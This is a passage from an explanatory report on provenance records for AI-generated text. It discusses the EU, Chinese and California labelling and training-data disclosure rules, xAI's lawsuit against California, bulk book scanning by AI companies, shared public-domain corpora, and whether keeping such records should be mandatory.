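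A curator can tell from the mark that an AI system generated or altered the content, but the law doesn't require the mark to identify the source text or the generation number. Short texts may also escape marking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because watermarking can lower the quality of very short texts. Many forum comments and product reviews are shorter than that.

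The rule also requires no label on content published before the duty began, as FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, points out. Text from late 2022 to mid-2026 will therefore probably remain the hardest part of the web to sort. It is too recent for its date to be evidence of a human author, and most AI text from those years is unmarked.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. AI services must put visible labels on content that could mislead the public and add hidden labels to a file's metadata. The hidden labels include the service's name or code and a number for the item. Platforms must check for these labels and warn users about content that seems to be AI-generated. This gives curators more information than the EU's minimum, but text copied out of a file loses its metadata.

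California's SB 942 requires large AI providers to embed the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier in the images, video and audio they generate. This gives curators of image datasets nearly everything they need to know about where a generated image came from. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help curators identify generated text in a crawl of web pages.

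### California's training data law

Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection and any cleaning or processing (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

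Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data generation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Assembly committee justified this requirement by citing the risks of bias and "model collapse". But the section requires only a statement of whether developers used synthetic data generation. They may explain its purpose, but they don't have to disclose the amount, the generating model or the source text, which determine whether synthetic data do harm.

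California's legal definition also leaves out some model-written text. The Civil Code describes synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Rephrasing fits this description fairly well, but a textbook that a model writes from a few keywords may not. Model-written web pages that a developer unknowingly crawls don't fit, because the developer didn't generate them.

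Early disclosures give little detail. OpenAI writes in its summary, "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Shen and colleagues compared three disclosures and found Anthropic's the most detailed, but judged that none was specific enough to lead to changes in training practice. Enforcement is also weak. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and it would probably be enforced through a consumer protection law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

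Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged even these modest duties. It sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

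In March 2026, a district judge refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law while the lawsuit continues, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the US.

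The trade-secret argument has some force against publishing a full list of datasets and weights, because it would help a rival copy a model. The argument is much weaker against a summary with a few broad categories, and xAI has already published such a summary for California.

### Who pays for missing records?

Companies would keep better records voluntarily if they were the ones harmed by not keeping them. But a website owner who publishes a thousand unlabelled AI pages saves the effort of labelling, while the harm falls on every developer who later crawls them. Labels can also drive readers away. Uuk's newsletter cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

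Large AI companies have somewhat better incentives, because their products add content to the web they train on. A watermark lets a company remove its own output from its next crawl, but the public gains little unless the company shares its watermark detector.

Companies that collected human data early have an advantage, as Shumailov and colleagues predicted. The advantage is fairly small for ordinary web pages, because anyone can still download old Common Crawl snapshots. It is larger for sources that have since closed or started charging, such as Reddit, and for private data such as chat logs. Early collectors may also know things about their data that no download includes, such as which pages they translated or filtered and why.

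### Old books and shared collections

Printed books are another source of text from before language models, and AI companies are buying them in bulk. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media. The companies order between 1,000 and a million used books at a time through a book-data company called ISBNdb. Workers cut off the spines, scan the pages and destroy what is left. The buyers have no preferred subjects and pay little attention to price. One bookseller who used to sell about 20 books a week now sells hundreds.

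Anthropic ran a similar operation called Project Panama. The company spent tens of millions of dollars in a year on millions of printed books, according to TMTPost. A US judge ruled in June 2025 that scanning purchased books for training was fair use, but the company had infringed copyright by downloading pirated ones. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

TMTPost presents the purchases as a response to model collapse, and ISBNdb advertises books printed before 2022 as free of AI text. But ISBNdb has a commercial interest in making that argument, and the buyers are anonymous. Books are also well edited, and buying them is legally safer than downloading pirated copies, so fear of collapse may be only a small part of the buyers' motive.

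The trade preserves human text for one company but may make it unavailable to everyone else. Many of the books are obscure, such as local histories and works in small languages. TMTPost names no title that has disappeared, but if a company did destroy the last copy, the text would survive only in a private database. The law adds to this risk because, as the article explains, a company that kept the printed book or shared the scan would weaken its legal position by allowing an extra copy to exist.

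Licensing would let authors share in the gains, but the prices on offer are low. An executive at the publisher Packt described offers of about $10 per book for a permanent training licence as unattractive. At that price, a million books would cost $10 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but most universities couldn't, and neither could a community building a dataset in its own language.

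Shared collections could reduce the advantage of the richest buyers. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it that performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size. Harvard's Institutional Books offers 242 billion tokens from nearly a million public-domain volumes, with catalogue records of their origin.

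Both collections come with documentation that a newcomer could not easily assemble alone, but they are small. Institutional Books would make up less than 2% of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. Its books are also old, because copyright protects most recent ones, whereas the bulk buyers choose almost only books with an ISBN, a numbering system that dates from around 1970. Public collections are therefore a poor substitute for purchases and licences when developers need text from the past fifty years.

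### Should provenance be mandatory?

The main argument for a legal duty to keep records is that they are easiest to make when text is generated. The company generating the text knows the model, the prompt and the source at that moment and can record them with almost no effort. Later curators can recover only part of this information, with much more work and many errors. Since the harm from missing records falls on others, companies have too little reason to keep them. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds the democratic argument that a few large companies control what the public knows about systems it increasingly relies on, and that disclosure laws can break that monopoly.

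Part of the case against requiring disclosure is that it is hard to enforce. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with food labels, which American regulators have rarely checked. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and federal agencies later gave up random checks. Training data are harder to check than vitamin content, because outsiders usually can't infer from a model's behaviour what it trained on. An honest record can also expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims that cost far more than the penalty for omitting information.

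A duty to keep records could therefore produce many vague or false ones, and trusting a false record might leave a curator worse off than having no record at all. Small developers would also spend a larger share of their budgets on paperwork than large ones, although PleIAs's top grades suggest that a small company can do it well.

Confidential audits would answer several of these objections. A regulator could run a detector on a random sample of a company's training data and estimate the synthetic share, as curators can for web sources. This would let the regulator check the company's summary without requiring the company to publish its datasets. Shen and colleagues also suggest research on cryptographic commitments, in which a developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove that it had used nothing else. But changing a single character produces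 a completely different fingerprint, so the fingerprint can't reveal whether a developer trained on a slightly reworded copy.

The case for a duty to keep records is strongest for companies that generate text in bulk. Lawmakers could require them to record the model, prompt and source collection of each batch, and pass that record on with the data. Curators could then estimate the gap without a separate file for every page. A duty to document each human author would be much harder to justify. The nurse on the health forum may have posted only because the forum didn't ask for a name, and might never have written the advice under such a rule.
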